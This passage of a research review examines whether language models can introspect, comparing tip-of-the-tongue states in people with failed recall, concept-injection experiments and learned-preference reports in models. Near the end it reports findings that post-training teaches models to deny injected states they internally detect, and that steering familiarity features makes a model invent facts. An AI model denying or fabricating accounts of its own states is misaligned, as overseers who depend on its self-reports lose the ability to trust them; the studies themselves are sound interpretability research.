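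*Can LLMs Introspect?* acknowledges that there is no agreed test for second-order computation, but suggests what stronger evidence would look like. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, not just to large activations. The model should also use that state for other purposes, such as expressing more doubt in its answers. Researchers should be able to separate what the state represents from the cue that triggers it.

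The definitions give different verdicts on the cases discussed so far:

| Case | Causal link | Privileged access | Lindsey's four conditions | Privileged access and second-order computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model infers its temperature from its own sentence | Yes, if it is right | No | No, the influence passes through the text | No |
| A model that researchers push towards "love" writes "I am thinking about love" | Yes | Yes | No, it may not have registered the thought | No |
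| A rule reports tampering when activations are large | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| A person feels they know "sextant" because the definition is familiar | No | Probably | No, the feeling is not grounded in the stored word | Arguably |

The last case shows how much the choice of definition matters. If the feeling arises only because the definition of "sextant" is familiar, it would be the same whether or not the word was in memory, so as a report about the stored word it fails any test that requires a causal link. But the feeling is about the person's own memory, and an onlooker lacks its basis. It might even pass Song and colleagues' test. Other people's recall can predict a student's results better than the student's own feeling does, but testing many people takes more effort, and the test considers only methods that take the same effort or less.

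A model is in the same position if it infers how sure it was from the familiarity of a town's name. Its reports need to be grounded if we want them to reveal the particular state they describe, but privileged access is enough if we only want to know whether asking the model tells us more than reading the transcript.

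## When a model has a word or fact but does not produce it

Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A language model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played, yet name the wrong band when asked who played their first gig at the Boardwalk. The fact is available to the model but not accessible from the second question. The name "Duvall" was similarly available but not accessible to the man on the plane, who also felt sure that he knew it. To find anything similar in a model, researchers have to show that the model has a fact it fails to produce, then check whether its reports or activations differ from those when it lacks the fact.

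### Facts that models store but fail to recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and had it complete the next sentence or answer a question about the fact. This resembles how the fact appeared in pre-training. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four short questions, two in the same direction as the article (from Oasis to the club) and two in reverse.

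Each model answered every question eight times, which gave each question q a grade:

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A fact counted as encoded, meaning stored, if the grade was above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks with the passage. It counted as known only if the grade was above 0.5 on all four questions.

The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer at once. Models built to reason in writing before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall at once, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The questions don't require a chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reasoning mostly helps a model find a stored fact rather than deduce it.

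Rare facts were the hardest to recall, even when they had been encoded. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. People also have more tip-of-the-tongue states for rare words.

The definitions produce part of this gap. Suppose a model passes each of the six tests 90% of the time, independently. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks for 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts, but all four questions for only 0.9⁴ = 66%. The model would seem to have a serious recall problem even though it does equally well with and without the passage. A slightly lower pass rate for rare facts would reduce encoding a little and recall a lot. The effect is smaller in practice because results for the same fact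 are not independent, but the size of the gap still depends on how many questions a model has to get right.

The comparison between the two directions avoids this problem because it uses the same number of questions each way. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts from direct questions and 74% from reverse ones. With multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that models have stored the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one. But a multiple-choice question shows the model the word "Oasis", which lets it use the direction it has already stored. Under either explanation, the model has the fact and needs a better cue to recall it.

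### Words that come out with a first letter

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, adapted Brown and McNeill's experiment for language models. They collected 2,406 dictionary definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, many of them for very rare words. They tested six open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which date from 2024 and are much weaker than today's best. The largest Qwen model was also used to reword each definition, so that no model could complete a dictionary entry from memory, and to list the answers that should count as correct.

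Each model had 21 attempts to name the word for a definition, one always choosing the highest-scoring token and 20 sampling at a temperature of 1. A word counted as a failure only if no acceptable answer appeared in any attempt. This rule can still count a word as a failure when the model would sometimes produce it. If a model gives a word with probability p on each sampled attempt, the word will be missing from all 20 samples with probability (1 − p)²⁰, which is 12% when p is 10%. The models failed on 15–29% of the English definitions and 57–72% of the Chinese ones.

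Xia and colleagues then showed the model the definition with four words to choose from, in four different orders. They classed a word the model had failed to produce as recognised if the model picked it in at least three of them, and as unrecognised if the model picked it in one or none. Recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

A model could pass this test by choosing the word that best fits the definition, even if it could never have produced that word. To see how often this happens, the researchers replaced the right answer with the wrong word that fitted best. The models consistently chose that word for 28–41% of definitions. Harder wrong options reduced the ratios to 5.7 to 1 and 3.2 to 1. When the researchers also required four of the models to define the word correctly, the ratios fell to 3.9 to 1 in English and 1.7 to 1 in Chinese.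 Under the strictest count, unrecognised words outnumbered recognised ones in Chinese.

The most important test therefore gave models a hint instead of options. After a model had failed, the researchers told it the word's first letter in English, or its first character in Chinese, and took 20 more samples. They compared this with a plain retry of the original request, because a model that has failed 21 times may still succeed on a later attempt.

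| | English words produced | Chinese words produced |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct hint added about 50 percentage points in English and 30 in Chinese, and it helped every model in both languages.

In the clearest case, the definition described the belief that countries should run their foreign relations without consulting or cooperating with others. The largest Qwen model answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. The correct answer was "unilateralism", which the model chose from four options whatever order they were in. When the researchers told it that the word began with "u", it wrote "unilateralism" in all 20 samples. It never did so without the letter or with a wrong letter. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that few cases are this clean.

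The letter hint helped about as much when a definition had one answer as when it fit several words, so it did more than identify which of several good answers the researchers wanted. Three annotators checked the English failures and judged that 330 of 640 definitions had a single answer. The hint added 50.5 points for those and 50.1 for the others.

How the model uses the letter is less clear. The letter might help it retrieve a word that the definition had already partly activated, or the model might search its vocabulary for any word that starts with "u" and fits the definition, as someone does with a crossword. To test this, Xia and colleagues gave four of the models the first letter of a word other than the answer. When the word was invented, the models never produced it in 1,600 English trials. When it was a real word that fitted the definition less well, they produced it for 14–21%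 of English definitions, compared with 53–73% for the right answer to the same definitions. But a crossword-style search would give the same results, because it would find only real words and return better-fitting ones more often.

The researchers therefore also compared right answers with wrong words that fitted the definition equally well. In English, the models produced 62% of the right answers and 33% of the wrong words. This favours retrieval, but the comparison used only 44 definitions, and in Chinese there was no clear difference. A search should also benefit most from a letter that few words begin with. In English, the hint worked for 65% of failures with the least common first letters and 56% of those with the most common, a small difference.

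Both explanations require the model to have the word stored, so the experiment is good evidence that these words were available but not accessible. The recognition test is a crude way to sort them, because when given the first letter, the model produced 63% of the English words it had recognised but also 49% of those it had not.

Reasoning in writing helped models produce words, as it had with facts. Xia and colleagues had the models think step by step and list candidates, without giving them any hint. This improved results over a plain retry by 31 points in English but only 6 in Chinese.

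### Blocking or incomplete activation in a model

A model that answers "isolationism" 21 times seems to show blocking, with a strong wrong word keeping out the right one. But in a language model every error looks like this. Treat each word as a single token and call the wrong one the rival. The ratio of their probabilities is then

p(target) / p(rival) = exp((z(target) − z(rival)) / T)

A model can fail to produce the target because the target's own score is low, as in incomplete activation, or because a rival's score is high. Since probabilities must sum to 1, a higher score for any token reduces the probability of all the others. Blocking is a separate explanation only if the rival does something more, such as lowering the target's own score inside the model.

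The first-letter test can't settle this, because either hypothesis predicts that the letter "u" will help: it rules out "isolationism" and also supports "unilateralism". The harm done by a wrong letter isn't evidence of blocking either, because giving the model a wrong letter amounts to telling it not to give the right answer. Jones's "axial", by contrast, was only a distraction, and nobody was told to avoid the word "alchemy".

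In Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, the evidence comes from the probabilities behind wrong answers.

Researchers asked nine post-trained models short factual questions and added up the probability of every token that could begin the correct answer. This total was at least 20% in 16–47% of wrong answers, and the share of such wrong answers was higher in larger models.

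Most of these cases are ambiguous. In about four out of five, the model began correctly and then went wrong, for instance by writing "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that the model was close to "Smith". The clear cases, in which the model gave the right beginning a probability of at least 20% but wrote a different one, make up only 3–10% of all errors.

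In the clear cases, Yeom and colleagues found that smaller models often failed to produce the correct answer because its probability was split between spellings. For a question about Saint Basil's Cathedral, one model gave the correct answer about 50% in total, split mainly between "Saint", "St" and "C", so the most probable single token was a wrong one, "Mos", at 31%. People have no obvious equivalent of this. In large post-trained models, nearly all the probability for the correct answer was on one token, but a wrong token had even more. That looks more like blocking, because the model could have produced the right answer if the wrong token had been less probable. Post-training seems to contribute to this pattern. In the clear cases, the average probability of the wrong token rose from 31% in the smallest post-trained Qwen model to 57% in the largest, but stayed near 30% in models that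 had only been pre-trained.

Xia and colleagues mostly studied a different kind of failure. If the beginning of a word has a probability of 20%, it will appear in at least one of 20 samples about 99% of the time (1 − 0.8²⁰). A word that never appears in 20 samples was probably much less likely than that, so the target itself was weak relative to everything else the model might have written.

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* comes closer to testing what makes a rival answer strong. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on artificial data in which one set of statements was 2 to 100 times as common as another. The two sets shared most of their wording but had different answers. The rate at which models gave the common answer where the rare one was correct rose in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio, so each doubling of the ratio added about the same amount. Larger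 models made more of these errors. In a real example, a model answered "Kim Jong Un" when asked for a famous singer in North Korea.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as popular knowledge suppressing less popular knowledge, which sounds like blocking. But in their formal account, the model neglects the distinctive part of the request ("singer") and responds to the shared part ("North Korea"). The right answer would then not be produced because its best cue has too little effect, which is closer to incomplete activation. A ratio of 100 to 1 can also arise because the competing answer is common or because the right answer is rare.

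Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, looked inside three small models for signs of the missing name. The models read descriptions of 200 objects, and the study compared their activations at the point where the name should come next with their activations after reading the name itself. For each object, the right name competed with ten others, and its score was 1 divided by its rank. A random ranking would give an average of

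(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11) / 11 ≈ 0.27

At the best layer, the averages were 0.76, 0.90 and 0.91, so the description alone had put the models in a state much closer to the right name than to the other names.

The study then compared objects that a model could name with objects it couldn't name but could match to the right description. The two groups' similarity scores did not differ significantly. The study also copied the activations for a description into a prompt that otherwise described nothing, and measured how much more likely the right name became than when the activations came from an unrelated description. This increase was 5 to 12 times smaller for the objects the models had failed to name. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that information about the missing names was reduced but not absent.

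Incomplete activation predicts this result, but the second measure makes it almost inevitable. Copying all the activations for a description is nearly the same as giving the model the description, and the study had already sorted the objects by whether the model could name them from their descriptions. A test of whether models form equally stable states for objects they can't name gave mixed results. The study did not try first-letter hints and covered only very small models. AI agents wrote the descriptions, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under the author's direction.

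To separate the two hypotheses, researchers would have to change the rival without giving any information about the target. The simplest way is to forbid the program to output "isolationism" and see what comes next. The target's new probability would be

p(target) / (1 − p(rival))

Suppose "isolationism" has a probability of 95%. If "unilateralism" has 4%, it rises to 80% once its rival has gone, and if it has 0.5%, it rises to only 10%. This would show whether the target is next in line, but not whether the rival had lowered its score. For that, researchers would have to intervene inside the model or in its training:

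| Change | Prediction of incomplete activation | Prediction of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid the rival as an output | Another wrong word usually replaces it | The target usually replaces it |
| Weaken the rival's internal representation | The target's score stays about the same | The target's score rises |
| Train on more examples of the rival and the same number of the target | The target's score stays about the same | The target's score falls |

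Weakening one representation may disturb others, and extra training on the rival may change how the model processes the definition. Researchers would therefore need to make the same changes to an unrelated word for comparison.

### Reports of a tip-of-the-tongue state

Whether the model can tell that it has the word "unilateralism" is a separate question from why it fails to produce it. Xia and colleagues investigated the first question by giving models a definition and letting them answer with the word, "TOT" if they felt that they knew the word but couldn't retrieve it, or "DK" if they didn't know it.

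They first asked this in a new conversation, where how often a model reported a TOT depended mostly on which company had built it. In a wider set of 14 models, Gemma 3 27B reported 4 TOTs for the 1,503 English definitions, and Mistral 7B reported 1,468. The number of words that the models failed to produce but recognised varied far less, from 132 to 521. Mistral reported a TOT for nearly every definition, so its reports can't have been tracking its failures.

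A new conversation also makes it unclear which word a report is about. For one definition, a model could produce the correct word, "adventure", but gave "e" as the first letter when asked separately, apparently because its answer was about "escapade". This resembles the negative TOTs of people who are thinking of a different word from the experimenter's. The researchers therefore repeated the question in the same conversation as the failed attempt, after truthfully telling the model that its answer was not the word they wanted.

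This made some models much readier to report a TOT. Llama 3.1 70B had reported only 10 in the new conversations, but now reported one for 78% of the English words it had failed to produce but recognised. The reports did not become more informative, though. To measure this, the researchers used an odds ratio:

OR = (odds of a TOT report for recognised words) / (odds of a TOT report for unrecognised words)

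The odds are the number of words with a TOT report divided by the number without one. An odds ratio of 1 means that a TOT report was equally likely for recognised and unrecognised words. The odds ratio was 1.06, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.50. If a model reported a TOT for half of its unrecognised words, this interval corresponds to a rate between 43% and 60% for its recognised words. In the new conversations, the odds ratio was 0.90.

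People do better than this. In the experiment with blurred photographs of celebrities, students picked the right name about 80% of the time after a TOT and 58% without one, an odds ratio of about 2.9. Nothing in the models' results suggests an effect of that size, although the tasks were too different for a precise comparison and Xia and colleagues did not test people on the definitions they used.

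In one such failure, the target word was "unilateralism". Given the chance to report a TOT in a new conversation, the model answered "isolationism" again. After the researchers rejected that answer, it said it didn't know the word, although it recognised the word every time and could produce it when given the first letter.

A modest effect would be hard to detect here, because each of the six main models failed to recognise only 18 to 41 English words. The recognition test is also a doubtful standard for judging the reports. When given the first letter, the models also produced about half of the English words they had failed to recognise, and a model that reported a TOT for one of the words it later produced may have been right. It would be more direct to check whether the reports predict which words the models produce when given the first letter.

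### Ratings, probabilities and probes

A model may have information about its failures that doesn't appear in its reports. Xia and colleagues therefore compared several signals from four models in both languages. They scored each signal by its AUC, the probability that the signal rates a randomly chosen failure as more likely to fail than a randomly chosen success. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

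| Signal | Failed or produced? | Recognised or unrecognised? |
|---|---|---|
| Written rating from 0 to 100, before any attempt | 0.50–0.59 | 0.48–0.56 |
| Probability of answering "Yes", before any attempt | 0.52–0.70 | Above chance in three of eight tests |
| Probe on the activations, before any attempt | 0.58–0.72 | 0.49–0.62 |
| Variety among the 20 sampled answers | 0.73–0.81 | 0.46–0.66 |
| Probability that the model's own answer is true | 0.72–0.84 | 0.47–0.61 |

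The written ratings are from the version that worked best, in which the researchers told the models to use the whole scale and avoid round numbers. Even so, the ratings did little better than chance. The other signals all predicted failure to some extent, but none reliably showed whether the model would recognise a word it had failed to produce.

The comparison in the first column is slightly unfair because the researchers asked the models how confident they were that they could pick the right word out of four, as in Hart's feeling-of-knowing experiments. A model that can recognise "unilateralism" but not produce it should give a high rating, yet that rating counts against it in the first column. The second column uses the right standard, and the ratings still did no better than chance.

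Part of the problem may be that written ratings are coarse. The models used between 3 and 19 different numbers, whereas the probability that an answer is true took hundreds of values. The probability of "Yes" also comes from asking the model about itself, but researchers read it directly instead of relying on the single word or number the model writes, which preserves small differences.

The measure in the last row of the table comes from a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues of models from before ChatGPT. Yeom and colleagues credit that study with showing that pre-trained models can be well calibrated if researchers ask in the right way. The newer results suggest that post-trained models' probabilities still contain useful information about the models' errors, even when the models' written ratings contain almost none.

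Stated confidence may still be informative when a model gives it after answering. Xia and colleagues asked for a rating before the model had tried to find the word. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, Gemma's ratings drew on its evaluation of a finished answer, which can't exist before there is an answer. Psychologists likewise distinguish a feeling of knowing from confidence in an answer already given.

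The probe's success is also not evidence of self-knowledge. Xia and colleagues tried to predict the failures from facts about the word, such as its length and how common it is. In Chinese, this worked better than any of the probes (0.73–0.75). In English, it reached 0.60–0.61, about as good as the probes for the two smaller models and worse than those for the two larger ones. Predicting a model's failures from how often the other five models failed on the same word worked best (0.86–0.93). The probe may therefore mainly detect that a definition is hard, which an outsider could also discover.

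Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues found the same pattern in people. For questions a person had missed, other people's recall predicted that person's results better than the person's own feelings did. Neither result proves that the individual has no special information, because most of the variation comes from some questions being harder than others, which a group's record measures very well. A better test would look at words that one model fails to produce much more often than other models do. If that model's own signals predict those failures after researchers have allowed for each word's general difficulty, the signals contain information specific to that model.

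### Familiar names and the decision to answer

Whether a model answers a question depends partly on whether it recognises what the question is about. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the mechanisms behind this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They worked with features, which are patterns in a model's activations that researchers can link to a particular concept or function. VentureBeat reports that the researchers found "default" circuits that make the model decline to answer. When a question concerns something the model knows, another group of features inhibits these circuits and the model answers.

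The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact, because the familiarity switches off the refusal and the model makes something up. Researchers also caused this failure deliberately. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model at first declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, a person the researchers had invented, but it made up an answer after they altered its activations to signal that the name was familiar.

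Ferrando and colleagues had found something similar in Google's Gemma 2 models (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features responded to athletes, films and other entities the model could recall facts about, and others responded to entities it could not recall facts about. Strengthening the "known" features made the model invent facts about unknown entities, and strengthening the "unknown" features made it refuse to answer questions about known ones.

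The "unknown" features also interfered with recall by weakening the attention the model uses to extract facts about a name. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the same signal is involved in both monitoring and control. A model that wrongly treats a name as unknown may therefore decline to answer and also become less able to find the stored fact, even when no wrong answer blocks it.

These features resemble cue familiarity in people in that they respond to something in the question, such as a person's name, and not to the missing answer. They also produce the error cue familiarity predicts, unjustified confidence about obscure facts about famous people. Similarly, someone who has often heard of an actor may feel sure they know where he was born.

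The resemblance might also help explain the poor ratings in Xia and colleagues' experiment. They filtered out definitions whose answer was a proper noun, so the models were not judging whether they knew a particular person or film. If models judge whether they know something mainly by recognising a name, these definitions may have given them little information to base that judgement on. The researchers did not test this.

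But experiments that change a feature and check whether the model answers or refuses show what the feature does, without establishing that familiarity activates it. Names that appear often in training data usually come with many facts, so a feature that responds to famous people could be detecting either the familiar name or the stored facts. Detecting the stored facts would be closer to direct access.

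Schwartz and Metcalfe separated the two in people by making some cues more familiar and some targets easier to remember. Researchers could do the same with a model by training it on texts about invented people. Some names would appear hundreds of times without useful facts, and others only a few times but always with the same fact, such as a birthplace. If the "known" features responded more to the frequent names, the model's decision to answer would depend on familiarity. If they responded more to the names whose birthplaces the model could recall, the decision would depend on what the model had stored.

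## Whether models can read or notice their own internal states

A model's reports about its internal states are hard to check because researchers usually don't know what those states contain. In concept injection, researchers avoid this problem by adding a pattern of activations that represents a concept, such as bread, and asking the model whether it notices anything.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey introduced the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for bread, he recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. He then added this vector at one layer while the model processed a different conversation:

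h′ = h + α × v

Here h is the model's activations for a token at that layer, v is the concept vector, and α sets the strength of the injection.

In the conversation, a researcher explains that he can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind, then asks whether the model detects one and what it is about. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the right concept.

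Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. None of the standard Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. When Lindsey injected "constellations", Opus 4.1 reported a sudden awareness of them, "specifically Orion and the Big Dipper". He warns that such details may be invented, since the experiment can confirm only that the model noticed an injection and named the concept.

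The method rules out reconstruction from the prompt because the prompt is the same with and without the injection. The only text that could reveal the injection is the model's own answer. Injecting a concept makes a model more likely to write about it, and the model could then notice the odd word. In one trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only then reported an injected thought. Lindsey counted answers like this as failures.

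An injection might also make the model more likely to say yes to any question. To check, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought only as a way to mention bread, so he invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

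In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, without mentioning injections. He filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. If he had also injected "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, it more often claimed the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting "bread" after the answer had no such effect, which suggests that the model was checking the word against its stored states from before the answer. The model's claim that it had meant to say the word was false, since Lindsey had chosen it, but the claim did depend on those states.

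Lederman and Mahowald repeated the main experiment with stricter controls, using 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They also asked each model whether someone had injected a thought into a different model. For injections at many layers, the models said yes about the other model as often as about themselves, so their answers there are not evidence of introspection. At other layers, they said yes more often about themselves, but even there an injection sometimes made Qwen agree to absurd claims. In 29% of trials at one setting, it reported feeling as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than its rate of detecting injections into itself, so a tendency to say yes explains some of the reports but not all.

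### Altered activations or just something unusual?

In Lindsey's main experiment, "my activations were altered" and "something here is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a model could succeed by reporting anything unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel add a "gaslight" condition to the experiment to separate the two claims. The prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept, such as sushi, and that everything it wants to say relates to sushi, but nobody alters its activations directly.

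When the models could answer only that they had detected an injected thought or had detected nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B roughly reproduced Lindsey's results. But they also reported injected thoughts in the gaslight trials. The researchers then added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama did about as well as chance and chose "injected thought" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also passed the test with two answers but failed it with three.

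These results show that when an open model reports an injected thought, we can't conclude that anyone has altered its activations. They are weaker evidence that the model can't read its internal states. Telling a model that it is obsessed with sushi also changes its activations, perhaps much as an injection does. A model that read its states perfectly might find "sushi" unusually active in both cases without knowing why. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor might not know where its states came from. The models could also have identified the gaslight trials from the prompt alone, so their failure is partly a failure to use the prompt. The researchers couldn't run this test on Claude, because only Anthropic can alter its activations.

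Models can also confuse an injected concept with something in a picture. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that accept images, asking each what it saw and whether it detected an injected thought. Gemma 3 27B did best. With a plain grey image, it detected and correctly named the injected concept in 35% of trials without also claiming to see it, and it gave three false alarms in 972 trials. But with stronger injections, it more often reported the concept as an object in the picture, in up to 51% of trials. When the image showed some other object, its success rate fell to 3%. With a reworded prompt, it reported injected thoughts for 93% of ordinary images with no injection, such as "temptation" for a picture of an apple.

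*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* rejects Singh and colleagues' contrast between detecting an anomaly and introspecting. On this view, a model that notices an anomaly in its own activations is introspecting, as long as its report meets Lindsey's conditions. The dispute is partly about definitions, since Singh and colleagues also require second-order computation. But it also matters in practice, because a model that can report only that something is unusual can't tell a user what the anomaly is.

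The same study used a second task that was harder to pass just by detecting that something was unusual. The researchers gave three open models ten labelled tokens, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked which one they had altered. On altered trials, the models' average accuracy was between 44% and 66%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. This overstates their general ability, because the researchers had kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best. When they injected random vectors of the same size, accuracy fell below chance, so the models were not simply reacting to the size of the change. An odd word in the text was not enough to produce the correct answer in this task either, since accuracy was also low when the researchers wrote the concept's name at that position and injected nothing.

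But finding where an injection occurred may require very little introspection. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B, an open model, which one it was. They also trained a simple probe to find the altered sentence from the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered.

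| Stage of pre-training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Even before training, when the model's weights were random, the probe was right 37% of the time. The network's architecture alone therefore spreads a trace of the injection to later tokens. During training, the model learns to report this kind of trace, but this doesn't show that it can inspect anything else, such as its reasons for an answer. The injections were also very strong, four times the size of a typical activation vector. Half of them used random vectors, which the models in the ten-token task could not locate.

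### Noticing something without being able to name it

The models Lederman and Mahowald tested often detected that a concept had been injected but couldn't name it. At their best layers, Qwen detected 54% of injections and Llama 32%, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 trials without an injection, respectively. Neither model correctly named more than 14% of the concepts at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (75%) were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%.

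Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models register that something has changed but not what it is. They then name the concept correctly only when the injection itself pushes them into writing the word. Three further experiments support this:

- Before asking the question, the researchers replaced the model's earlier reply, "Ok.", with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." This raised correct naming by up to 18 percentage points in Qwen, and detection by up to 11.
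- When they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it detected the injection about as often but, at the later layers, mentioned the concept much less.
- Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, and its correct ones between about 15 and 43 words in, depending on the layer.

The second experiment is the most convincing because it changed naming while leaving detection almost the same. The wrong guesses are weaker evidence. Lederman and Mahowald told the grading model to be "extremely lenient", so it probably counted many near misses as correct, which would leave mostly unrelated words among the wrong guesses.

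Some results suggest that models have access to the injected concept. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave Gemma the same injections but asked it for the first word that came to mind. It named the concept in only 3% of trials, compared with 31% when they asked about injected thoughts. So its answers depended on the question as well as the injection. But they found this in just one of the six models.

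In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues stopped the injection before asking Qwen2.5-Coder 32B to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. They read its choices from a layer near the end of the network, not from its written answers. With the most helpful prompt, these choices were right 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% for death, but never for cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the injection's effects persist, not that the model recognises them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point.

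Lederman and Mahowald titled an earlier version of their paper *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, a distinction psychologists also draw about TOTs. They have since changed the title and decided that their earlier analysis of the question about another model was incomplete.

A model that detects that a concept has been injected but can't name it resembles a person in a tip-of-the-tongue state, except that the person knows a lot about the missing word. Someone trying to recall "sextant" knows that it is a navigational instrument and would reject "apple" at once, whereas Qwen gives "apple" as its answer.

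The difficulty is also different. A person in a TOT has trouble producing the word, while a model given an injection can produce the word more easily but has trouble noticing that anything has happened. Some of Lindsey's failed trials were the reverse of a TOT, in that the word came without the feeling. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model denied detecting a thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Unlike the missing word in a TOT, the injected concept also isn't the answer to any question the model is trying to answer. A closer human comparison might be someone who walks into a familiar room and senses that something has changed but can't tell what.

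Telling models that an injected thought may feel "on the tip of your tongue" doesn't seem to help them detect it either. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried a prompt that used this phrase and also described injected thoughts as strong associations. Both models they tested gave more false alarms and fewer correct detections than with the usual prompt.

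### How the answer changes from no to yes

Macar, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. Features they call gates push the model towards answering "No" and are most active when there is no injection. An injection activates many other features, each sensitive to a different kind of change, which together weaken the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal values during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept depended largely on other mechanisms in later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between detecting an injection and naming the concept.

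The researchers also checked whether some concepts simply push the model along a single "yes" direction. If they did, the difference between two concept vectors could trigger detection when added or when subtracted, but not both. For 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts, both adding and subtracting the difference triggered detection, so the model must be sensitive to several kinds of change.

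Post-training seems to create the ability to detect injected thoughts. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injected thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Post-training also seems to teach models to deny what they detect. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection of fairly weak injections rose from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that it has detected nothing.

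Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found signs that a model detected injections without reporting them in its answer. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. But when they applied the model's final scoring step to earlier layers, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% after an injection, then fell sharply in the last few layers. When they added a text explaining how models might introspect, the probability in the final answer rose to 39.9% after an injection and only 0.8% without one.

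However, the same text lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75% to 38%, so the effect depends on the model. Injections also made the first model up to 26 percentage points more likely to say yes to questions it was unsure about, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?" Some of the increase may therefore come from uncertainty rather than from detecting the injection.

### Reports about learned preferences

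Injections don't occur in ordinary use. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, instead studied reports about preferences that a model had acquired in training. They repeated the condo and refrigerator experiment on open models, training the models to make the choices but not to describe them.

A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to choose according to the intended preferences long before it could report accurately. Early in training, its choices correlated with those preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

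Atkinson and colleagues tested whether accurate reports used the same parts of the model as the choices. They built 32 pairs of models, each trained on one new imaginary person. One model in each pair started from the early version and reported inaccurately, and the other started from the late version and reported accurately. They estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones.

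This fits the idea that accurate reports draw on the same stored preferences as the choices. But every accurate model started from the late version and every inaccurate one from the early version, so the longer training could have caused the difference in some other way. In a more direct test, a smaller model that normally reported poorly did markedly better when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers out of 40. They suggest that a model can describe its preferences only if it stores them early enough in the network for the parts that produce descriptions to use them. As in the original experiment, though, the model may only be retrieving a stored preference.

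### Predicting labels computed from internal states

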